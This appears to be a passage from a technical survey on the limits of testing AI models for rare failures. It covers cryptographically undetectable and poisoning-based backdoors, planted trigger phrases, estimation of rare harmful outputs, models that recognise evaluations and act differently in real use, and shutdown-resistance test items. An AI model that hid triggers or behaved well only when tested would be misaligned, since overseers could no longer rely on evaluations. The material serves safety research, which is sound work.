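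Srivastava's Theorem 7.3 uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Each input has two parts, and the unsafe model fails when they match under a secret rule based on this function. Random test inputs match with probability 2^(−n). The deployment environment has the trapdoor and can make the two parts of every input match, so δ is 1. According to the theorem, no tester with realistic computing time can tell the safe model from the unsafe one noticeably better than guessing.

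The tester must not know the rule or be able to compute it. Srivastava acknowledges that this condition is essential, because a tester who could compute the function forwards could produce matching inputs at will.

Even under that condition, the proof omits testers who make a clever guess. It covers only those who reverse the function, compute it forwards or guess uniformly at random. In RSA, a standard trapdoor function, 1 maps to itself under every key, so a tester could submit 1 for both parts and trigger the failure on the first query.

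Adding a secret random offset to the rule closes the gap, because every input then matches with probability 2^(−n). But m queries then succeed with probability at most m/2^n, however much computing power the tester has, so the proof no longer needs the function to be hard to reverse. The theorem therefore adds nothing to the random-key argument when the tester sees only inputs and outputs.

Cryptography matters when the tester has more than that. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company could secretly make the model approve any application with a few altered digits, then sell the alterations to applicants. The bank would see nothing unusual when it tested the model on ordinary applications.

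Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a version without cryptography. The model checks a random condition with n parts, and any given input satisfies it with probability 2^(−n). They suggest n = 2048 as an example. Someone who knows the condition can make any input satisfy it with at most n small changes. This defeats a tester who can only send queries, but anyone who inspects the model, or sees enough altered inputs, can learn to alter other inputs the same way.

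Their main black-box result replaces the condition with a digital signature, a tag that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. The model contains only the checking part. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient tester can find a single input on which the altered and original models differ. Even someone with a full copy of the model and many working triggers can't produce a new one. The proof assumes that forging signatures is computationally hard, which the random key doesn't require. (Srivastava describes their method as using pseudorandom functions.)

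A tester with a full copy of the model might still notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues hide the backdoor from inspection as well in two kinds of model, random Fourier features and neural networks with one hidden layer, by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can then distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one, even with its weights and training data. Both kinds of model are far simpler than a language model.

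Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less power. If the model learns the trigger rule from labelled examples, the training procedure is a method for learning that rule. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

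Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was a hard cryptographic problem.

This result is of little help to a black-box tester, because the defender starts with examples of triggers. A fixed passphrase is easy to install by poisoning and easy to learn from a few triggered prompts, but almost impossible to find by sending queries.

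### Failures with a pattern

Choosing the queries can greatly reduce the number of tests needed if the tester knows something about the shape of the trigger set. Suppose a model fails on every prompt longer than some limit, and the longest prompt it accepts has 100,000 tokens. One query at the maximum length reveals the failure. The tester can then find the exact limit with another 17 queries, each halving the range of possible limits. If one test prompt in a thousand is over the limit, random testing takes 1,000 queries on average to produce the first failure.

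The tester can then find δ by counting how many users' prompts exceed the limit, without scoring any answers. The saving depends on the model failing on all longer prompts. If it fails only between 40,000 and 41,000 tokens, it passes the query at the maximum length and the tester learns almost nothing. Red-teamers look for patterns like these, so their success rate is not an estimate of ε.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

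In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) restrict the kinds of model an attacker can build. In their game, the attacker starts with a function that answers yes or no, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and alters the function so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which pair it received.

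Both functions must belong to a known class. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can be almost certain of the right answer if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of answers.

Their defender works as follows:

1. Collect the suspect function's answers to about 1/(5ε) random inputs. A sample this small contains no altered answer at least 80% of the time.
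2. Learn a new function in the class from the sample, and use it to predict the answer to the input in question.
3. Repeat with fresh samples, and flag the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer.

For ε = 0.001, each sample has about 200 inputs. If d is 10, the proof guarantees that the defender is right at least 85% of the time, given enough repetitions. If d is about 33, the guarantee falls to 50%, no better than chance. Kaneko notes that d is so large for current language models that bounds of this kind provide little information.

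The defender in this game only has to judge one given input, whereas a tester doesn't know which inputs to worry about. Flagging deployment inputs with this method wouldn't give a useful estimate of a rare trigger rate either. With d = 10, it may flag up to 10% of ordinary inputs, so false alarms could far outnumber real triggers if the trigger rate is 0.1%. The guarantee also requires a random trigger. An attacker who can choose the trigger along with the original function can make detection impossible.

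A decision tree computes its answer from a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. When all inputs are equally likely, known methods can learn a small decision tree efficiently from chosen queries. According to Christiano and colleagues, nobody knows whether this can be done efficiently from random examples alone. Any gain from choosing the queries would be in computing time, because random examples contain enough information for a learner with unlimited time.

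A defender who can inspect the tree doesn't need any queries and can just count the questions the tree uses to reach its answer for the suspicious input. An answer reached after ten questions applies to only one input in 1,024, so a change that affects very few inputs tends to involve an unusually long series of questions. For general programs, Christiano and colleagues show under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even with the full code.

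### When the developer has seen the test

Random testing works because the test inputs are new to the model. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what a tester can learn if the developer may have trained on the test set. A model trained this way could memorise the test answers and fail on everything else.

The answer depends on how concentrated the inputs are. Suppose k inputs account for all but a fraction γ of what users send. A large enough sample covers most of those k inputs, and a model that has memorised the right answers to them will do well in use. Talwar gives the example of a transit agency's chatbot, which must answer "How much is a monthly pass?" correctly whether or not the question was in its training data.

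Talwar proves that such a test can evaluate a model accurately only on distributions close to this small-support form. The proof is another two-point argument, using two models that both answer correctly on every input in the test. On all other inputs, one is right and the other is wrong. The tester can't tell the models apart, so the tester's error is large unless the test covers most of the inputs in deployment.

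Testing can still take many samples under the small-support condition. With k = 1,000 and a deterministic right answer to each input, Talwar's formula requires about 2.6 million samples for an error of at most 0.15 + γ with 90% probability. By comparison, the 738 fresh scored inputs mentioned earlier guarantee an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability.

For rare failures, γ also has to be well below the failure rate. Talwar cites word counts from Reddit, where 1,000 words make up nearly three quarters of all occurrences and 100,000 words make up nearly 99%. The remaining 1% is ten times the trigger rate in the running example, so every trigger could lie outside even the 100,000-word list.

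### Correcting a model with its own answers

Talwar then allows the tester to send further queries and to draw fresh inputs that come without correct answers. The gain comes from self-correctors, procedures that query a slightly faulty program on other inputs to work out what it should have answered on the original one.

Parity functions, the odd-or-even checks mentioned earlier, show how this works. To check the answer to an input x, the tester picks a random input r and makes a third input by flipping the bits of x wherever r has a one. For a true parity function, the answer to x is "odd" if the answers to the other two inputs differ and "even" if they agree. If the model is wrong on one input in a thousand, there is at least a 99.8% chance that it answers both of those inputs correctly, even when x itself is a trigger. Repeating this with new random inputs and taking a majority vote makes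 an error very unlikely.

The tester compares the corrected answers with the known answers in the test set to see whether the model is close to the right parity function or to a wrong one. The tester also compares them with the model's own answers on fresh inputs to see how often the model departs from that function. For inputs of d bits and an error of about α, this takes on the order of d/α² labelled inputs and as many unlabelled ones, ignoring logarithmic factors.

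Talwar proves a similar result for functions that depend on only a few bits of the input. In both cases the tester must know which class of functions contains the right one, and the input distribution must not be too uneven. There must also be enough labelled inputs to identify the right function within that class, because querying the model cannot provide that information.

With self-correction, the tester doesn't need to obtain new right answers, but the number of tests still depends on 1/ε. If the model departs from a parity function only on triggers, the tester detects this only when one of the fresh inputs is a trigger. A user who applied the corrector to every input would get the right answer on triggers without finding them first. This works because the right answers follow an exact rule that connects different inputs. The closest current practice that Talwar mentions is shuffling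 the options in multiple-choice questions. A safe reply to an open-ended request has no comparable relation to the replies to other requests.

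## Experiments on rare failures in language models

Safe replies to open-ended requests don't follow the exact rules that Talwar's self-correctors need. To estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting failures, researchers have therefore looked for statistical patterns, such as how the highest risk among a set of queries grows with the size of the set. Their methods can forecast failures that become gradually more likely from one input to the next, but not failures caused by an isolated trigger that no test input has hit.

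### Rare outputs of small models

In 2024, Wu and Hilton studied the problem on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Their models had one, two and four layers, which made them small enough to check estimates by brute force. To measure how often a model's most likely next token was a particular target, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight simple distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal digits. They picked targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs, in which counting occurrences of the target would almost always give zero.

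The brute-force figures are imprecise for the lowest probabilities. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, and the standard deviation of that count is about two.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target. They use the model's gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect the output, to sample promising inputs more often. They then correct for this oversampling with importance weighting. If the search finds no input that produces the target, the estimate is zero.

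Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's internal activations on each run into two parts, then combines the first part from every run with the second part from every run. The 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial samples, some of which may produce the target even if no real run did. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

Both approaches beat plain counting, and the search methods did best overall. Both approaches need the model's weights, and the search methods also need the exact probability of each input.

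Many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a real tester doesn't have the true probabilities. Their method reaches the rare output in stages. For example, it might keep the 10% of activations that come closest to producing the target, vary them, keep the closest 10% of the results, and repeat. Six stages would then reach an event with a probability of one in a million.

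When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate, so it can do better when underestimates count more heavily, as they would in an audit for catastrophic failures.

All of these methods can fail when the trigger is isolated. Suppose a model fails only when a whole passphrase is present, and half the passphrase has no effect on the output. The gradients then don't point towards the passphrase, and no activation on an ordinary input is closer to failure than any other. Parulekar and Liu also start from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, which may assign almost no probability to the activations that a trigger produces.

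### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues made forecasts for full-size chat models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. They started from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled output shows the behaviour in question. This probability can differ greatly between two queries that both get a refusal when tried once. One may produce the behaviour once in a thousand runs and the other once in a billion.

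To forecast the riskiest of n deployment queries from m test queries, they proceed as follows:

1. Find the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share against the score.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score at that point, converted back to a probability, is the forecast.

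On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one test query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in a thousand has at least 10⁻³. The factor is then 3/4, because the size of the exponent falls from 4 to 3. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about 2%, for the riskiest of 100,000.

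The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest of many draws approximately follows one of three standard forms. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of exceeding a high value x is about e^(−(x−μ)/β), where μ and β are constants, so its logarithm falls in a straight line as x increases. Jones and colleagues chose this form by analogy with training, in which a model's loss falls predictably with more optimisation. Picking the riskiest of n queries is also a kind of optimisation. The method has to be judged by how well it forecasts, because the analogy doesn't prove that it works.

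### How accurate the forecasts are

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each. For each query, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the tested model would answer with one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. This calculation requires the model's token probabilities but not its weights. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

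On average, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than just the top ten, was off by 2.4 orders. The forecasts' average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

The forecast errors varied widely around the average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. If the average is for the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

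It did better at forecasting how many queries would have an elicitation probability above a threshold, such as 50%, when few or none of the test queries exceeded it. The average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of about six, compared with 3.7 orders of magnitude for the bell curve.

A fixed sentence is a narrow definition of failure, because a model can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled 100 to 500 outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. Anyone who can query the model can do this. The forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of only about 1.5. But 100 samples can't measure probabilities much below 1%, so this experiment gives little evidence about the very rare failures in the main one. The method also requires many runs, at least 100,000 for 1,000 test queries.

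Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown, along with 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad action were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts from the bell curve. When no test prompt had made the bad action more likely than not, which is when a forecast matters most, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively.

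The queries in these experiments were more alike than real users' queries. The same model wrote every query about a given substance from the same instruction, and the system prompts came from one template filled in with different domains and tones. This similarity makes a smooth progression from weak queries to strong ones more likely.

### What a trigger does to the forecast

Suppose that on ordinary queries, the safe and unsafe models in the running example both have the elicitation probabilities from the forecasting example. The unsafe model also fails 90% of the time on triggers, which make up one query in 1,000. A test set of 1,000 queries contains no trigger 36.8% of the time. When that happens, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 queries is 0.6%, while the true figure is almost certainly 90%. The same queries would give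 exactly the same forecast for the safe model, for which it would be about right.

This is consistent with extreme value theory, which describes what happens as the number of queries grows without limit. Triggers determine the largest scores only when the test set is large enough to contain several of them. With fewer queries, the line describes the ordinary failures, which contain no information about the trigger. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to show the extreme tail, and that their forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest.

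The forecasts are still useful for the many failures that build up gradually. They also show that a deployment can be risky even if no single query is risky.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

Measuring a small elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, describes a method that needs fewer. They first showed how often safety-trained models fail if someone keeps repeating a request. They sent 313 harmful requests, none written as a jailbreak, to five models and used another model to judge the replies.

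| Model | Requests with a harmful reply when the model always picks its likeliest token | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid taking 10,000 samples for every request, they make a less safe copy of the model. They find the direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove it, which makes refusals less likely. They sample k replies to the request c from the copy and calculate

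estimated risk = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ | c)/q(xᵢ | c)] h(xᵢ)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the original model and the copy assign to the reply xᵢ, and h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. This is importance weighting applied to outputs instead of inputs.

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 runs and the copy once in ten. If the copy makes every harmful reply 1,000 times as likely, each one has a weight of 0.001. About 50 of 500 samples from the copy will be harmful, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. A tester who instead took 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

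In practice the copy makes some harmful replies much more likely than others, so the weights vary and the estimate is less precise. Angell and colleagues reduce the variation by blending the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally matched those from 10 to 20 times as many plain samples (10,000). The comparison is a weak test for the rarest failures, though. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁴ happens once in 10,000 runs on average, and seeing it once is compatible with rates from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison also leaves out requests with no harmful reply in the plain samples. A request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ is therefore included only about one time in ten, and when it is,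 the rate estimated from plain samples is at least ten times too high. Some of the method's estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which no practical number of plain samples could confirm.

The method requires the model's weights, and it assumes that the less safe copy fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has a kind of harmful reply that the copy almost never produces, a typical estimate will be too low. In the running example, the risk for a prompt without the trigger is zero, so a perfect estimate for that prompt would also be zero and would give no evidence about the risk for a prompt with the trigger.

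### From one wording to another

Angell and colleagues also measured how much the wording of a request affects the probability of a harmful reply. They had the language model Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. The estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording.

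Plain sampling confirmed the pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, drawing 100 samples per wording from Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful reply for 11% of the requests in their original wording and 61% in their riskiest rewording. A precise estimate of the failure rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another, even when no one has planted a trigger.

Angell and colleagues then tried to predict the risk of unseen queries. They split the 7,725 rewordings at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand for deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a risk of at most τ, the predicted probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

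1 − F(τ)^n

The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. Each request had 25 rewordings, and the split was random, so the chance that none of a particular request's rewordings landed in the evaluation set is about 0.7²⁵, or one in 7,500. Nearly every "unseen" query was therefore a new wording of a request already in the evaluation set. The deployment set was also only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, while Jones and colleagues made forecasts for deployment sets up to 900 times as large as theirs.

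This method can't predict a risk higher than any in the evaluation set. At the trigger rate of the running example, a set of about 2,300 evaluation queries has roughly a 10% chance of not containing the trigger. If it doesn't, and no ordinary query has a risk above 50%, the predicted probability that any deployment query has a risk above 50% is zero. The true probability is 99.6% for a deployment of about 5,400 queries.

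### Running the same prompts many times

Several recent studies send each prompt to a model repeatedly and report how often the answer changes. They measure the randomness in the model's answers using only its outputs.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts.

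Some of this variation came from the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed on 27% of prompts with one judge and 32% with another. At temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely token, the label still changed on 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes this to small differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistent judging.

The changes were concentrated in borderline requests. Of the 112 prompts that asked for copyrighted material, 89% had unstable labels, while none of the 15 about self-harm did. Stable labels in such a test are not evidence that a model has no planted trigger. A model with one could look stable because it refuses every time without the trigger and complies almost every time with it.

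In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran 90 prompts up to 100 times each on four models. With three runs per prompt, all four had average safety scores between 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1. With 100 runs at temperature 0, Gemma 3N E4B gave a harmful reply 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B did so 1.3% of the time.

The comparison between Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Gemma's failure rate was about four times as high when only harmful replies counted, 11 times as high when other failures to refuse were added, and 2.5 times as high when gibberish was also included. GPT-OSS-20B produced gibberish in 6% of its replies, while Gemma produced almost none.

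Broadwater multiplies these rates by the number of expected queries to estimate incidents in deployment. This gives about 5,400 harmful replies from Gemma per 100,000 queries. The calculation assumes that every user query resembles the test prompts, which came from a safety benchmark. If only one query in a hundred resembles them and the rest produce no harmful replies, the estimate falls to about 54.

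A hundred runs of one prompt also provide less information than one run each of a hundred prompts. If all 9,000 runs were independent, the standard error of Gemma's 5.4% failure rate would be about 0.24 percentage points. If each prompt either always fails or never does, there are only 90 independent results, and the standard error is 2.4 points. The true standard error is between the two. Broadwater warns that correlated runs would make the usual error estimates too small.

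Repeating the same prompts doesn't help find an unseen trigger either. In the running example, 90 random prompts have a 91% chance of all missing the trigger, however often the tester repeats them, while 9,000 different prompts have only about a 0.01% chance of all missing it.

### Planted triggers that leak

Repeated runs on prompts without the trigger could still help if the model sometimes misbehaved on them, but the lower bound for random tests assumes that it never does. Researchers who plant triggers can check this assumption because they know which prompts contain the trigger.

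According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), Geigel was the first to hide a trigger like this in a neural network, in 2013, and others, including Hubinger and colleagues (2024), have since studied such triggers in large language models.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, the question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the model learns to agree with the user instead. If the attack succeeds, the trained model follows the wrong suggestion almost every time the phrase is present. Without the phrase, its accuracy stays at about 88%.

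A tester would have to guess the phrase. If they knew it was a pair of words from a list of 10,000, they would have 100 million pairs to try. The theory would predict the unchanged accuracy, but its assumption is stronger than that. Two equally accurate models can still differ in which questions they get wrong or how they phrase their answers, and a tester with both models could use these differences to tell them apart.

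Other planted triggers are less exact. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports how often triggers of one to five words worked in three models, with 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 ordinary queries in each set-up. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time in every set-up, but the bad behaviour also appeared on some ordinary queries. The last column of the table follows from the formula for seeing a first failure.

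| Words in the trigger | Bad behaviour on ordinary queries | Random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8–1.2% | 250–370 |
| 2 | 0.2–0.3% | 1,000–1,500 |
| 3 | 0.1–0.2% | 1,500–3,000 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.1% | 3,000 |

Some of the ordinary queries may have contained the trigger words by coincidence. This makes no difference to a black-box tester, because the trigger set includes every input on which the model departs from its safe counterpart. The lower bound still holds, but the leaks raise ε in these models to about the value in the running example or somewhat above it. An evaluation with several thousand varied prompts would probably catch all of these models, as long as the tester recognises the behaviour.

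The figures for the longest triggers are imprecise. A rate of 0.1% means about five queries out of 5,000, which is compatible with true rates between 0.03% and 0.23%. At 0.03%, a tester would need about 10,000 tests. The reported rates fall at first as the trigger gets longer, then level off at 0.1%, but there are too few cases to tell whether this is a real floor. Someone who wanted to avoid detection could train the model on near misses so that only the exact phrase triggers the failure.

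*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also made models answer harmful requests, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A tester might therefore succeed without guessing the exact word. If one word in a hundred worked, adding a different random word to each of 299 harmful requests would give a 95% chance of triggering the behaviour at least once. But the researchers chose the alternative words themselves, so their result doesn't show what fraction of all words would work.

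Planting a harmful trigger can also make a model behave worse when the trigger is absent, according to earlier findings cited in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). This would break the assumption that the safe and unsafe models behave identically on ordinary inputs, and make the unsafe model easier to detect. Partly for this reason, the paper studies a harmless trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase that switches a model from English to French.

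*You Are the Trigger* cites one trigger that consists of several short strings spread over a conversation, and another that takes effect when someone fine-tunes the model. If a tester sends only single prompts, the first has a test trigger rate of zero, and no number of tests will reveal it unless it leaks.

These experiments show that some triggered models are easier to catch than the theoretical worst case, but they provide little evidence about the hardest ones. A study can count a leak only if it appears in the sample, and researchers choose triggers for convenience, not to defeat the best available test. The experiments also don't show how often ordinary training creates a trigger by accident, or how much such a trigger would leak.

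### Models that recognise tests

A model could also behave differently because it detects that someone is testing it. The trigger is then any feature that makes an input look like real use. Such features are rare in testing and common in deployment.

Models can often tell tests from real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reviews findings that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify tests of its alignment from transcripts and often understood their purpose, and that Claude 3 Opus remarked without prompting that it might be taking a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that the most capable current models can often recognise evaluations too.

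The size of the effect is hard to measure. Li and colleagues compare transcripts of tests with transcripts of real use, and find that which tested model seems most aware can depend on which model produced the real-use transcripts. A question that draws out one model's awareness well can do little better than chance on another.

A model may also recognise a test without behaving differently in it. If it does behave differently, the number of tests needed depends on how often it fails to recognise one. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it takes its input for real use. It recognises 95% of test inputs and mistakes 20% of deployment inputs for tests. Then ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.8. If the misbehaviour is visible, 59 random tests have a 95% chance of revealing it. If the model instead recognises 99.9% of test inputs, ε is 0.001 and the same chance requires 2,995 tests.

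The average rate at which a model recognises tests is not enough to tell whether testing will work. A model that recognises tests "often" might be easy or almost impossible to catch, depending on how rarely it mistakes a test for real use. Those mistakes may also be concentrated in certain tests. If a model recognises every prompt in one benchmark, running more prompts from that benchmark will not help, even if the model would mistake half the prompts in another benchmark for real use.

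## What published safety tests are large enough to show

Most published safety tests are fixed lists of a few hundred to a few thousand prompts, so before running a test, a developer can calculate what a clean record would show. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) does this for eight test suites. The harm rate is the probability that a random test prompt gets a reply that the scorer marks as harmful. A clean record on a typical suite is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, weak evidence against 0.1% and almost no evidence against 0.01%.

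### Comparing two harm rates

Kaur compares an elevated harm rate p with an acceptable rate rp, where r is between 0 and 1. With r = 0.5, the question is whether the model fails at rate p or half as often. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is its probability under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one. For n independent prompts,

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

By Bayes' rule, a clean record multiplies the odds that the model has the elevated rate by the likelihood ratio Λ. If Λ is 0.1, the odds fall to a tenth of their previous value. If Λ is 1, the record is no evidence, because the odds don't change.

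AdvBench has 520 prompts. Suppose a tester initially considers harm rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. If none of the prompts produces a harmful response, Λ is 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability falls only to about 44%.

To bring Λ down to a threshold T, the tester needs

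n ≥ ln T / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ ln(1/T)/(p(1 − r))

If the acceptable model never fails, r is 0 and this is the earlier formula for seeing a first failure. With r = 0.5, the number of tests doubles, because a model with the acceptable rate sometimes fails too, which makes a clean record weaker evidence that a model is acceptable.

The same formula gives the lowest elevated rate against which a clean record can provide useful evidence. If a developer can afford at most N prompts, that rate is about

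p_min = ln(1/T)/(N(1 − r))

With N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and T = 0.5, the lowest failure rate at which a clean record would halve the odds is 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. This limit depends on how many prompts the budget allows, and a developer with an automatic scorer may be able to run more than 100,000.

Kaur derives T from the harm a wrong decision would cause. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is C times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and that the odds before testing that the model has the elevated rate are O. Release is justified only if OΛ is at most 1/C, so T = 1/(CO). With C = 100 and even odds, T is 0.01, which takes 915 prompts for an elevated rate of 1% and 9,204 for 0.1%. If the probability of the elevated rate before testing is 10% instead, the same two rates take about 480 and 4,800 prompts.

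It makes more sense to read p as the rate the tester wants to rule out than as the actual harm rate of a category, which the tester doesn't know. Kaur sometimes treats it as the actual rate, as in the advice on what a laboratory may claim about "a category with a one percent base rate". A clean record on AdvBench is evidence against a 1% failure rate, because a model that failed 1% of the time would get a clean record only 0.5% of the time.

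Kaur also concludes that above a certain rate, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single failure. When comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, it is 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale. However, both results favour the lower rate, because a model that fails 1% of the time would produce about five failures in 520 prompts. A clean record favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14, and a record with one failure favours it by a factor of about 7.

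With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, a single failure counts against the model only if the elevated rate is below about 0.27%, as Kaur acknowledges. A clean record is stronger evidence for the model than a single failure is against it only if the elevated rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

### Eight test suites

Kaur gives the sizes of five of the eight suites. The percentages in the table follow from the formulas for a clean record, if the prompts are independent.

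| Suite | Prompts | What counts as a failure | Chance of a clean record at a 1% failure rate | Chance of a clean record at 0.1% | 95% upper limit after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Refusing a safe request | 8.1% | 77.9% | 1.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Harmful reply | 4.3% | 73.1% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | Harmful reply | 1.8% | 67.0% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | Harmful reply | 0.5% | 59.4% | 0.57% |
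| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | Wrong multiple-choice answer | below 0.001% | 12.2% | 0.14% |

If the failure rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to have more than a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Seven of the eight suites are that large. A rate of 0.1% requires 2,995 prompts, and none of the suites has that many.

The harm rates in these calculations are assumptions that Kaur took from published estimates and applied to every suite. The only figure specific to each suite is its number of prompts, so the audit doesn't rank the suites by quality. The suites also measure different things. The smallest and largest in the table don't test for harmful replies, so a perfect score on either would not bound the rate of such replies. Kaur puts all eight on one scale because developers cite them to support the same kind of claim about deployment.

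Comparing two models' failure rates takes more prompts than setting a limit on one model's rate. Kaur simulated how often a test would detect the difference between a model that fails 0.5% of the time and one that fails 1% of the time. The probability of detection was 14.9% with XSTest's 250 prompts, 18.7% with HarmBench's 400, 22.6% with AdvBench's 520 and 59.3% with SafetyBench's 2,100. Reaching 80% takes about 3,679 prompts per model.

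That calculation treats the two models' results as independent, although testers usually give both models the same prompts. If the safer model fails only on prompts where the other model also fails, about 1,350 shared prompts are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the models. Sharing prompts doesn't reduce the number needed if the models fail on unrelated prompts.

Kaur's table of claims shows how many prompts a clean record must contain to support each claim, with r = 0.5:

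| Claim | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the elevated rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with the elevated rate had less than a 5% chance of a clean record | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
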